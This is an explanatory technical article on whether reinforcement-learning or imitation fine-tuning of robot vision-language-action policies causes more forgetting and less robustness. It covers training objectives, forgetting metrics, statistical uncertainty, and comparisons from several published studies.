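# Forgetting and robustness in robot policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning or by imitation

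## What are imitation and reinforcement fine-tuning of a robot policy?

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that maps camera images, and often the robot's joint readings, to the robot's next movement. Researchers usually train one by imitation. Operators steer robot arms through many tasks while a computer records the camera images together with the operators' commands, and the network learns to reproduce the commands. The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is built from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet. It takes a written instruction along with the images, so a single network can do many tasks.

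A policy with broad training seldom does well enough on one particular robot or task, so its users fine-tune it, meaning they train it further. Imitation fine-tuning, also called behavior cloning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the policy on demonstrations of the new task. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning lets the policy attempt the task and strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The policy before fine-tuning is called the base policy.

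Fine-tuning can go wrong in two ways. The policy may lose skills it had before (forgetting), or it may learn the new skill in a form that fails when the table, the object or the arm's starting pose differs from those in training. Such changed conditions are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD). Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested for the first problem by training a policy to pick up a can and then checking how well it still opened and closed drawers. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested for the second by training a policy to put objects on a plate and then changing the objects, tables and starting positions. A policy that still opens drawers may well drop the can on an unfamiliar table, so passing one kind of test doesn't show that a policy would pass the other.

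### From camera image to movement

Both of those studies started from OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with about seven billion parameters. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the model's three parts. A pair of pretrained vision encoders turns one image of 224 by 224 pixels into feature vectors, a small projector network converts these into inputs for a language model, and the language model (Llama 2) uses them and the instruction to produce an action. The action is seven numbers. Six shift and rotate the gripper, and the seventh opens or closes it.

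Language models output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the developers had to turn numbers into tokens. They divided the range of each of the seven dimensions into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with one token per bin. Each range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the recorded values, because a few extreme values would otherwise widen the bins and make ordinary movements less precise. If the range for sideways movement were −2.56 to 2.56 centimetres per step, each bin would cover 0.2 millimetres. At each time step the model outputs seven tokens, the robot moves, and the camera provides a new image. The developers trained the model on 970,000 recorded robot episodes and went through the data 27 times, whereas language models usually go through their training data once or twice.

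Other policies differ in how many actions they output at once and in how they represent them. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, also takes images from a wrist camera and the robot's joint readings as input. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Selective Robotic Disassembly* (2025) reports that it predicts a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in one pass, and that it outputs them as real numbers and is trained with a loss that measures their absolute distance from the demonstrated actions. According to *RL Token* (2026), the π0.6 model produces chunks of 50 actions, enough for one second of control.

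Such regression returns one action per situation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts it with generative action heads, which can represent several good movements for the same scene. The two common kinds, diffusion and flow matching, both turn random noise into an action. In flow matching, training blends a demonstrated action chunk $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$ from the noise to the action. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and takes a few steps along the predicted directions. The π0 and π0.5 models work this way.

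Standard RL algorithms need to know the probability the policy gave each action it took, so the policy's output format matters. OpenVLA provides this directly, since it assigns a probability to every bin. For real-valued outputs, researchers can treat the prediction as the centre of a bell curve and train a small extra head to estimate its width. Flow matching is harder because its steps are deterministic once the initial noise is fixed, so the policy does not explore during denoising. Computing the probability of the final action is also inaccurate when there are few steps. *πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding random noise at the denoising steps during training, which gives each noisy step a known probability. One of its two variants trains a network to set the amount of noise, then discards that network after training.

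Chunk length also affects how well RL works. In a simulated test with π0, Chen and colleagues found that the success rate after imitation alone rose from 65.2% with 5 actions per chunk to 72.6% with 20. After RL, however, chunks of 10 did better than chunks of 20, with success rates of 95.5% and 89.2%. With long chunks the policy makes fewer decisions per attempt, and it becomes harder to tell which decision led to success.

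### The two training objectives

For a policy that outputs probabilities, the imitation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)\big]$$

and the usual RL loss, the policy-gradient loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(o,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a$ given observation $o$ and instruction $\ell$. $D$ is the set of demonstrations. The advantage $A$ is positive when the action turned out better than expected and negative when it turned out worse. Regression and flow-matching policies replace the logarithm in the first formula with their own measure of distance from the demonstrated action.

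The formulas look alike, but they use actions from different sources. Imitation trains on the demonstrator's actions, regardless of what the policy would have done. If the base policy gave a demonstrated movement a probability of one in a thousand, the loss still pushes that probability up, and more strongly than for a likelier movement. RL trains on actions the policy has just sampled, which is what "on-policy" means. A one-in-a-thousand movement will rarely come up, so RL mostly adjusts how often the policy does things it already does.

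The observations also differ, because demonstrations show scenes that a competent operator passed through, while RL attempts show scenes that the policy's own actions produced, including fumbled grasps. The scenes in RL attempts therefore change as the policy changes. This difference matters more for a robot than for a program that answers a single question, because every movement alters the next camera image, and small errors can carry an imitation policy into scenes that no demonstration covered.

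Imitation and RL also differ in their training signal. Demonstrations label every step, so 80 steps at seven tokens each give the policy 560 correct answers. An RL attempt of the same length may give it a single bit, success or failure. However, RL can also learn from failed attempts, because a negative advantage makes their actions less likely, and the imitation loss has no term that does this. Shenfeld and colleagues point out a useful intermediate case, in which the advantage is 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, and RL becomes imitation of the policy's own successful attempts. The training data are still on-policy, but nothing pushes the policy away from failure, so an experimenter can use this case to find out whether the on-policy data or the push away from failure matters.

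A reward is sparse if the robot receives it only for completing the task or one of a few stages of it. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the simplest version, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a variant that also favors speed, with a penalty of 1 for every step before the end and a large extra penalty if the attempt fails.

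### PPO and GRPO

The two RL algorithms common in this field differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from the current situation. An action has a positive advantage if more reward follows it than the critic predicted. Liu and colleagues built their critic as a small add-on to OpenVLA's transformer. When they gave the critic a separate transformer instead, the policy earned about the same reward, but training was 35% slower and needed 83% more GPU memory.

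PPO also limits the size of each update. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clipping holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a typical value, the policy gains nothing more from a good action once that action has become 1.2 times as likely as before. The comparison is always with the most recent policy. Many small, clipped updates in the same direction can therefore still take the policy far from where it began.

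Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the critic. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it out for VLAs: the policy makes $K$ attempts at the same instruction, and attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action within an attempt shares that attempt's number, good and bad moves alike.

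Liu and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on their pick-and-place task and found PPO consistently better. They suspect that GRPO's estimates become unstable when each action changes the scene for the next one. In *Simple Recipe Works*, however, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA with GRPO on four tasks in the same simulator and raised average success by 19.4 percentage points. They limited the starting conditions to 40 object positions and 4 rotations on a single table, which probably made the attempts in a group easier to compare.

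### LoRA and KL divergence

Updating all seven billion parameters of a VLA is expensive, so most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are weight matrices, not actions or advantages. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, and together they hold about 262,000. For OpenVLA-OFT, Hu and colleagues count roughly 100 million trainable LoRA parameters against 7 billion in the whole model. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$, leaving a single set of weights. Liu and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA for both imitation and RL, so LoRA cannot explain the differences they found between the methods.

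LoRA limits the form of the change in the weights. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in behavior, that is, how far the policy's probabilities over actions have moved from those of the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid o)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the base policy $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned policy $\pi_\theta$ is zero when they agree everywhere, and it grows as the fine-tuned policy becomes less likely to take actions that the base policy favored. The order of the two policies matters. If the base policy chooses between two grasps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned policy chooses evenly, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)$ is 0.37 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0)$ is 0.51. The second quantity becomes very large when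 the fine-tuned policy often takes actions that the base policy almost never took. Shenfeld and colleagues call the first quantity "forward" KL, but Hu and colleagues use that name for the second, so it is safer to check the formula.

Some RL methods add a penalty to the loss for KL divergence from the base policy. Shenfeld and colleagues left this penalty out, and Hu and colleagues set it to zero, so any tendency of their RL policies to stay close to the base policy must come from the rest of the training.

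### Why RL starts from a few demonstrations

A policy that never succeeds can't learn from sparse reward. In GRPO, if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. PPO has the same problem, because a critic trained only on zero rewards will predict zero, which also makes every advantage zero. The policy also learns nothing in GRPO from groups in which every attempt succeeds. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes discarding both kinds of group, and stopping early on one set of tasks because the policy had become so reliable that groups with both successes and failures were hard to find.

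For this reason nearly every RL study first gives the base policy a short round of imitation on the target tasks, a demonstration warm-up. The amounts vary widely, as the settings of Hu and colleagues show:

| Tasks | Policy | Warm-up demonstrations | Success before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, object suite | OpenVLA-OFT | 10 | 55.6% |
| LIBERO, spatial suite | OpenVLA-OFT | 10 | 56.9% |
| LIBERO, long-horizon suite | OpenVLA-OFT | 432 | 83.0% |
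| RoboCasa | π0 | 240 | 18.9% |
| ManiSkill | OpenVLA | 140 | 51.6% |

RL can greatly improve a policy that rarely succeeds at first. Tan and colleagues started from a policy that had received one demonstration and succeeded less than 4% of the time, and 15 rounds of RL brought it above 97%. But some attempts must succeed on each task, and an average success rate can hide whether they do. Ten tasks at 50% have the same mean as five at 100% and five at zero, but in the second case RL has no successes to learn from on the five failing tasks. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) therefore proposes reporting "reward coverage", the share of tasks with at least one observed success.

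The warm-up is not always necessary. Liu and colleagues found that 140 demonstrations roughly halved the number of simulated steps PPO needed, but the policy trained without them reached a similar final reward. The extra reward they gave for a correct grasp may have helped by giving that policy something to learn from before its first complete success.

Because of the warm-up, an "RL policy" in this literature has usually had some imitation training on the target tasks too, so studies that compare the two methods are usually comparing a little imitation followed by RL with more imitation. Hu and colleagues also measure changes from the warmed-up policy, so their forgetting results leave out whatever the warm-up itself erased.

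### The simulated benchmarks

Most of the experiments use four simulated environments. LIBERO is a benchmark for robots that learn one task after another, with suites that vary, for example, where a bowl stands, which grocery item goes into a basket, or how many steps a task takes. ManiSkill is a physics simulator for manipulation tasks, and Liu and colleagues used it for their pick-and-place scenes. SimplerEnv is a simulator for evaluating policies meant for real robots, and Shenfeld and colleagues used it for their can and drawer tasks. RoboCasa covers everyday household tasks in varied scenes. Many of these tasks, such as turning on a faucet or pressing a coffee machine's button, involve no picking and placing.

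Most RL fine-tuning is done in simulation because RL needs many attempts, and each must be judged a success or a failure. Hu and colleagues allowed up to 10,240 attempts per task, and the simulator judged each one automatically. In the real-robot setup of *RL Token*, a person has to label every attempt. Chen and colleagues say they train in simulation before moving the policy to a physical robot because their method needs so many attempts.

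## How are forgetting and robustness measured?

Researchers measure forgetting by comparing a policy's success rates before and after further training, and robustness by comparing them under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Papers differ in which rates they compare and how they average them, and some standard measures can make a ruined policy look stable.

### The success matrix

In a typical forgetting experiment, a policy trains on several tasks in turn, and after each one the experimenter tests it on all of them. Let $S_{i,j}$ be the success rate on task $j$ after training up to task $i$, and let $S_{0,j}$ be the base policy's success rate on task $j$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, built this kind of grid for classifiers, and robot researchers now fill it with the percentage of attempts that succeed. Here is an invented example with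 three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| After task 1 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| After task 2 | 80 | 85 | 55 |
| After task 3 | 70 | 80 | 95 |

Hu and colleagues compute three figures from such a grid. Average final success is the mean of the bottom row:

$$\mathrm{AVG}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}S_{T,j}=\frac{70+80+95}{3}=81.7.$$

Negative backward transfer (NBT) is the average drop between the moment the policy finished learning a task and the end of the sequence. The last task has had no time to decay, so they leave it out:

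$$\mathrm{NBT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(S_{j,j}-S_{T,j}\right)=\frac{(90-70)+(85-80)}{2}=12.5.$$

Forward transfer is the change in success on a task caused by the training that came before it:

$$\mathrm{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(S_{j-1,j}-S_{0,j}\right)=\frac{(45-40)+(55-60)}{2}=0.$$

The zero is the result of a 5-point gain on task 2 and a 5-point loss on task 3 cancelling out. NBT also needs careful interpretation, because it measures change from the policy's success rate right after learning a task. Success on task 1 ends 20 points below that rate but still 20 points above the base policy's.

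None of these three measures covers skills that the base policy had but fine-tuning didn't train. For those, Hu and colleagues add held-out success, which they call zero-shot success. It is the final policy's average success on tasks outside the sequence. If the policy in the example had scored 50 and 30 on two such tasks at the start and 40 and 30 at the end, its held-out success would have fallen from 40 to 35. They introduced this measure partly because forward transfer depends strongly on the order of the tasks. Of the four measures, it also comes closest to showing whether a robot can still do its old jobs, which is what its owner would worry about.

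### Why NBT figures from different papers don't match

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, use another formula. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who ran the pick-and-place comparison.) Their version comes from the paper that introduced the LIBERO benchmark, *LIBERO* (2023):

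$$\mathrm{NBT}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{1}{T-j}\sum_{i=j+1}^{T}\left(S_{j,j}-S_{i,j}\right).$$

It averages each task's drop over all later stages, then divides the sum of these averages by the number of tasks. In the example, task 1 is down 10 points after task 2 and 20 points after task 3, an average of 15. Task 2 is down 5. Task 3 has no later stage, so it adds 0 but still counts in the divisor, giving (15 + 5 + 0)/3, or about 6.7. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) computes the same drop per task but excludes the last task from the average, which gives 10. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) reports backward transfer, which has the opposite sign, and the same policy would score −12.5.

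The same grid therefore gives four different forgetting scores, and NBT figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Publishing the whole grid is useful because readers can then recompute whichever version they need.

Definitions of "forward transfer" vary even more. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* uses the term for success on each task right after training on it. In the example, that would be 90, while Hu and colleagues' formula gives 0. *LIBERO* averages the success rate over 11 checkpoints saved while the policy trains on the task, so a policy that learns quickly scores higher. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* compares the policy's learning curve on a task with that of a policy trained from scratch on that task alone.

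Even "average success" can be ambiguous. Liu, Kim and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.0% and an NBT of 69.6 points for a π0 model trained on ten tasks in a row. A policy that lost that much could hardly average 91% after the last task, so the 91.0% is almost certainly the average measured just after the policy learned each task.

### How a collapsed policy gets a good score

A policy that never learned much will show little forgetting, because it has few skills to lose. Hu and colleagues saw this when they replaced their VLA with a small network of about 12 million parameters. Its average success on the training tasks fell from 66.8% to 13.1% after RL on five tasks in sequence, yet its NBT was only 11.4. Forward transfer was −63.4, which means that the policy had already lost most of its ability on each later task before training on it. RL then failed to restore that ability,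 so $S_{j,j}$ was low and success had little room to fall afterwards, which kept NBT small.

*LIBERO* contains a milder case. On the long-horizon tasks, with old demonstrations mixed into the training, a policy with a recurrent network forgot half as much by NBT as one with a transformer (0.16 against 0.32). But the area under its success curve, which combines success while learning a task with success on it afterwards, was only 0.08, against 0.32 for the transformer.

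NBT can also penalize a good policy too heavily. Liu, Kim and colleagues point out that a fall from 90% to 0 adds 0.90 to NBT and a fall from 40% to 0 adds only 0.40, though both policies have lost the task completely. They tested GR00T N1.5, a pretrained VLA, and a small transformer trained from scratch, keeping only ten recorded time steps from each earlier task. Both lost nearly everything they had learned, but GR00T's NBT was 0.766 and the small policy's was 0.339, because GR00T had learned far more to begin with (85.1% success against 36.7%). They propose dividing each drop by $S_{j,j}$, so that complete forgetting always counts as 1. However, when a policy peaked at 5%, one or two unlucky attempts can then look like total forgetting.

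Liu, Kim and colleagues also measure how much retraining a policy needs to regain its earlier peak performance, as a fraction of the original training. If the fraction is small, the policy has kept much of what it needs even though its success rate has dropped. This doesn't measure how well the robot works now, since a robot may be unable to open a drawer until it has had another hour of training.

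### The trade-off curve

Suppose an imitation run ends at 80% on the new task and 55% on the old tasks, while an RL run ends at 70% and 65%. It isn't clear which method forgets less, because the imitation run also learned more. With a lower learning rate, imitation might have ended at 70% on the new task and either 50% or 68% on the old tasks. RL would forget less in the first case, and imitation would in the second.

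To compare methods at the same level of new-task success, Shenfeld and colleagues trained many models per method under different settings and plotted each as a point, with new-task success on one axis and old-task success on the other. They then found the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on one axis without doing worse on the other, and fit a curve through the models within 2 percentage points of it. For their robot experiment, they tried three batch sizes and seven learning rates, and tested each policy on 100 random positions of the can.

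This is much fairer than comparing one run of each method, because neither method is judged on a single learning rate. Hu and colleagues, for instance, compared RL with imitation using one setting for each, so their result is weaker evidence of what a carefully tuned imitation run could do.

However, the curve keeps the best runs, and some of them are there by luck. With 100 attempts, a measured success rate near 50% can easily be off by 10 points, so a 2-point cutoff will partly select lucky measurements. A method with more runs also gets more chances to be lucky. Testing the selected models again on fresh positions would remove most of this bias.

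### Success in changed conditions

The simplest measure of robustness is the success rate in OOD conditions. Taken alone, it mixes two things, how well the policy does the task at all and how much the change hurts it. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the relative drop,

$$P=\frac{\mathrm{OOD}-\mathrm{IND}}{\mathrm{IND}},$$

where IND is success under the training conditions. This equals the ratio OOD/IND minus one. Two of their tests show why both numbers are needed:

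| Condition | Imitation: success | Imitation: ratio | RL: success | RL: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | | 93.8% | |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 0.92 | 84.4% | 0.90 |
| Unseen arm pose | 33.9% | 0.43 | 79.7% | 0.85 |

On the unseen tables, the RL policy's success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than the imitation policy's, but both kept about the same share of their normal success, so RL's lead came from being better at the task in the first place. With the unseen starting poses, RL did better on both measures. The success rate matters most when choosing a policy for a factory. The ratio of unseen to normal success is more useful for testing whether a training method makes policies robust, but it is misleading on its own, since a policy that succeeds 20% of the time everywhere has a perfect ratio of 1.

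OOD tests also differ in how far they are from the training conditions. Liu and colleagues trained with 16 table designs but only one starting pose, so a new table was a familiar kind of change, while a new starting pose was a kind that never occurred in training.

How success is defined can also change which policy ranks higher. With strong distracting textures covering the scene, the imitation policy grasped the right object more often than the RL policy (83.9% against 80.2%) but completed the task less often (55.7% against 63.0%). Separate tests are needed to show whether a policy acted on the instruction, because a scene with one object and one plate already suggests what to do.

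### Too few attempts and too few training runs

A measured success rate is an estimate from a limited number of attempts. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is about $\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way with 10 attempts per task, and by about 10 with 100 attempts.

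Real-robot studies often use fewer than 25 attempts per condition. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action models and found that 10 to 20 was typical, and that none of the papers reported confidence intervals or paired statistical tests. Arkhangelskiy estimates that distinguishing two policies whose success rates differ by 5 percentage points would take 600 to 1,500 paired attempts for each combination of policy and object, using only success and failure data. Recording how long each success took gives more information per attempt. With that method, 25 to 30 attempts were enough to distinguish two pairs of policies with similar performance, but not the closest pair.

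Forgetting is harder to measure than success because it is the difference between two uncertain success rates. If a robot attempts a task 100 times before fine-tuning and 100 times after, and succeeds about half the time in both cases, the margin of error on the drop is about 14 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. Averaging over four such tasks halves the margin to about 7 points.

*Memory Without Curation* (2026) shows this uncertainty by plotting the range of true success rates compatible with the data. It assumes beforehand that all rates are equally likely, so $s$ successes in $n$ attempts give a Beta$(s+1,\,n-s+1)$ distribution. For 8 successes in 10, the central 95% of that distribution runs from 48% to 94%. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) instead resamples the recorded outcomes 10,000 times to see how much the success rate varies.

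Neither method accounts for variation between training runs. *Beyond Reconstruction* uses one set of random seeds for the starting conditions of the test attempts and another for training the policy. A thousand attempts with one trained policy give a precise success rate for that policy, but they don't measure how much the rate would change if the policy were trained again. Liu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both report three seeds for their main results. Liu and colleagues give standard deviations, while Hu and colleagues give standard errors, which are smaller by a factor of 1.7 for three runs, so their error bars can't be compared directly. With only three runs, a 95% interval also extends 4.3 standard errors each way. Hu and colleagues' NBT of 0.3 ± 0.5 for sequential RL on LIBERO's spatial tasks then becomes an interval from about −1.9 to 2.5, which still rules out serious forgetting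 on those tasks.

Running several seeds does not measure the effect of task order. *LIBERO* found that performance could change considerably with the order, so Hu and colleagues repeated their spatial experiment with three other orders.

Choosing checkpoints by their scores can also exaggerate forgetting. *LIBERO* keeps the best of the checkpoints saved while the policy trains on a task. The scores are noisy, so the highest is likely to be a lucky one, and $S_{j,j}$ will tend to be too high unless the experimenter tests the chosen checkpoint again.

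### Held-out tasks that resemble the trained ones

How informative held-out success is depends on which tasks are held out. In LIBERO's object suite, Hu and colleagues trained their policy to put tomato sauce, butter, milk, chocolate pudding and orange juice into a basket. The held-out tasks were to put ketchup, barbecue sauce, salad dressing, cream cheese and alphabet soup into the same basket. In RoboCasa, they trained the policy to turn on the sink faucet, and one held-out task was to turn it off.

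Success on held-out tasks similar to the trained one can rise because practice with one grocery item helps with the next, while an unrelated skill gets worse undetected. Shenfeld and colleagues tested drawer opening after training on a can, which is a stricter test of whether old skills survive because opening a drawer takes a different movement. Chen and colleagues found that the benefits of RL carried over to similar tasks but not to new kinds of goal, so the result can depend on how similar the held-out tasks are to the trained ones. A study that tests both similar and dissimilar held-out tasks should report them separately.

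Even scores on trained tasks can overstate a policy's ability. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) points out that a standard LIBERO test keeps the instruction, scene, objects and goal from training and only shifts the starting layout slightly. A high score may therefore reflect a nearly memorized movement.

Low starting scores cause the opposite problem. Hu and colleagues' base policy succeeded on 19.6% of attempts at the held-out grocery tasks, so even a complete loss of those skills would have appeared as a drop of only 19.6 points.

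## Does reinforcement learning preserve untrained skills better than imitation?

In all three studies that directly compare reinforcement learning with imitation on VLAs, the policies fine-tuned with RL kept more of their older skills. The gap ranges from a few percentage points to nearly 80, and much of that variation probably comes from how the teams set up their imitation runs.

### Picking up a can, then opening a drawer

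Shenfeld and colleagues trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in SimplerEnv and then tested it on opening and closing drawers, an old skill that has little in common with the new one. In training, the can started from each point of a 10 by 10 grid covering about 23 by 44 centimetres of table.

The imitation runs needed demonstrations from every grid point. The team collected them with RT-1, an earlier robot policy from Google, so no human operator was involved. They kept ten successful attempts per point, 1,000 in all, and each imitation run trained on the full set once.

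The RL runs used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, without clipping or a critic. In each round, the policy attempted the task five times from every grid point, 500 attempts in total, and earned 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The team normalized these rewards to get the advantages. They also gave RL the same settings as imitation, which matters because they compared the methods' trade-off curves rather than single runs.

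As the RL policies got better at the new task, their success on the old one hardly changed, whereas the imitation policies got worse at the old task as they improved on the new one. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this as the general pattern in a figure covering the robot task and three language-model tasks. They report the robot result only as a plot and discuss how the gap varies between tasks only for the language models. The robot experiment therefore shows the direction of the effect but does not give a usable estimate of its size.

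The comparison also covers only one new task and one old skill, and using RT-1 as the demonstrator may have affected the result. If RT-1 reaches for a can in a way OpenVLA rarely would, imitating it changes OpenVLA more than imitating a more similar policy would. Demonstrations from another source could have caused more or less forgetting.

### Five tasks in a row

Hu and colleagues tested whether a policy keeps its skills as it learns a series of new tasks. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on five LIBERO tasks, one after another, using GRPO and LoRA. The policy made 10,240 attempts at each task (5,120 in the long-horizon suite), saw no demonstrations during RL, and never returned to an earlier task. Continual learning researchers usually include this plain sequential training as a lower bound because they expect it to cause severe forgetting.

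It forgot almost nothing. The table also shows two checks with other policies and simulators, each with four tasks in sequence. The arrows show the change from the warmed-up policy to the policy at the end of the sequence.

| Tasks | Policy | Average success (%) | NBT | Held-out success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, spatial | OpenVLA-OFT | 56.9 → 81.2 | 0.3 | 51.5 → 57.1 |
| LIBERO, object | OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6 → 93.2 | 1.0 | 19.6 → 25.4 |
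| LIBERO, long-horizon | OpenVLA-OFT | 83.0 → 89.8 | −2.4 | 83.3 → 86.6 |
| RoboCasa | π0 | 18.9 → 29.5 | −0.1 | 18.8 → 21.5 |
| ManiSkill | OpenVLA | 51.6 → 70.9 | −1.0 | 40.0 → 51.0 |

The long-horizon row is the most informative about old skills. Before RL, the policy already succeeded on the held-out tasks 83% of the time, which left room for a large drop, and some of those tasks call for movements that the RL tasks did not include. For example, RL trained the policy to put a book into a desk caddy and mugs onto plates, while the held-out tasks included turning on a stove and closing a mug inside a microwave. The policy had done about as well on the held-out tasks as on the training tasks before RL, which suggests that the 432 warm-up demonstrations covered both. If so, the policy kept skills that it had learned by imitation and then stopped practicing.

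The RoboCasa row is much weaker evidence, because the policy started at only 19% and the standard error on its NBT is 2.1 points.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the result held under other conditions. When they moved the camera, changed the lighting or shifted the robot's base from one task to the next, NBT stayed between −0.5 and 0.6. With three other task orders, it stayed between −0.3 and 1.6. They also trained one policy on 30 tasks in a row, drawn from the three LIBERO suites, and it still did well on the early tasks at the end. They plot the results of that run but give no average. Because the run used every task in the three suites, it left none held out and measures only forgetting of trained tasks.

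As an upper limit, they also trained a policy on all the tasks at once, so it had no earlier tasks to forget. Its average success was at most about 5 points higher than the sequentially trained policy's. In the three settings with the largest gaps, doubling the number of attempts on the weakest task closed them.

### Extra protection against forgetting

The team also added six established anti-forgetting methods to the same RL training. The success rates below are averages over the three LIBERO suites.

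| Method | How it protects old skills | Average success (%) | Held-out success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential RL | No protection | 88.1 | 56.4 |
| Dynamic weight expansion | Trains separate LoRA matrices for each task | 86.8 | 51.5 |
| Expert replay | Adds an imitation loss on stored demonstrations | 85.9 | 53.0 |
| Dark experience replay | Holds outputs on stored data close to their earlier values | 83.4 | 54.9 |
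| SLCA | Trains the pretrained trunk more slowly than the action head | 80.3 | 55.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks | 78.4 | 54.8 |
| RETAIN | Keeps only half of each task's weight change | 76.3 | 54.4 |

Plain RL had the highest average success in every suite. Two methods beat it on held-out success in one suite each, but by at most 1.3 points. If anything, the comparison favored the other methods, because Hu and colleagues tuned those methods' special settings but did not tune plain RL.

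This is probably because, when NBT is already near zero, a method that restricts weight changes has almost no forgetting left to prevent and makes new tasks harder to learn. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, ended the spatial suite at 66.1%, while plain RL reached 81.2%. We can't infer from these results how well the same methods would work with imitation, which has much more forgetting to prevent.

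These experiments took about 3,600 GPU-days in total. In the published version, Hu and colleagues say they looked for consistent trends and do not claim statistical significance. The trend is very consistent, but most of their experiments compare one kind of RL with another, and only one compares RL with imitation.

### The same sequence by imitation

For comparison, Hu and colleagues repeated the spatial sequence with imitation in place of RL, starting from the same warmed-up policy and using 432 demonstrations.

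| LIBERO, spatial | RL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average final success (%) | 81.2 ± 0.4 | 29.9 ± 2.3 |
| NBT | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 78.7 ± 1.9 |
| Held-out success (%) | 57.1 ± 1.1 | 1.1 ± 0.9 |

Imitation left the policy far worse than at the start, when it succeeded on 56.9% of attempts at the training tasks and 51.5% at the held-out ones. The held-out tasks were also very similar to the training tasks, since all ten require the robot to put a black bowl on a plate and differ only in where the bowl starts. After the five rounds of imitation, the policy could hardly ever pick up the bowl from a place it had not just practiced.

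Forward transfer was −53.8, so the policy had lost almost all of its initial success on the later tasks by the time training reached them.

The table's figures imply that imitation did teach each new task well, though. Its average of 29.9% over five tasks adds up to 149.5 points. The last task can account for at most 100 of these, so the other four averaged at least 12.4%. Those four had dropped by 78.7 points on average since the policy learned them, so it must have averaged at least 91% on them at first. The RL policy averaged 81.2% with almost no forgetting, so it probably averaged about 81% on tasks it had just learned.

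Imitation trained the policy further on each task than RL did, so the two runs are not matched on new-task success. This is the main reason to doubt the size of the gap. A gentler imitation run that stopped at 81% might have kept more of the old skills. Hu and colleagues report only one imitation configuration, with 600 training steps in batches of 256. Their appendix lists no separate learning rate for it, so it presumably used the RL rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. That is higher than six of the seven rates that Shenfeld and colleagues tried with OpenVLA, but the rates aren't strictly comparable because the two models have different training losses.

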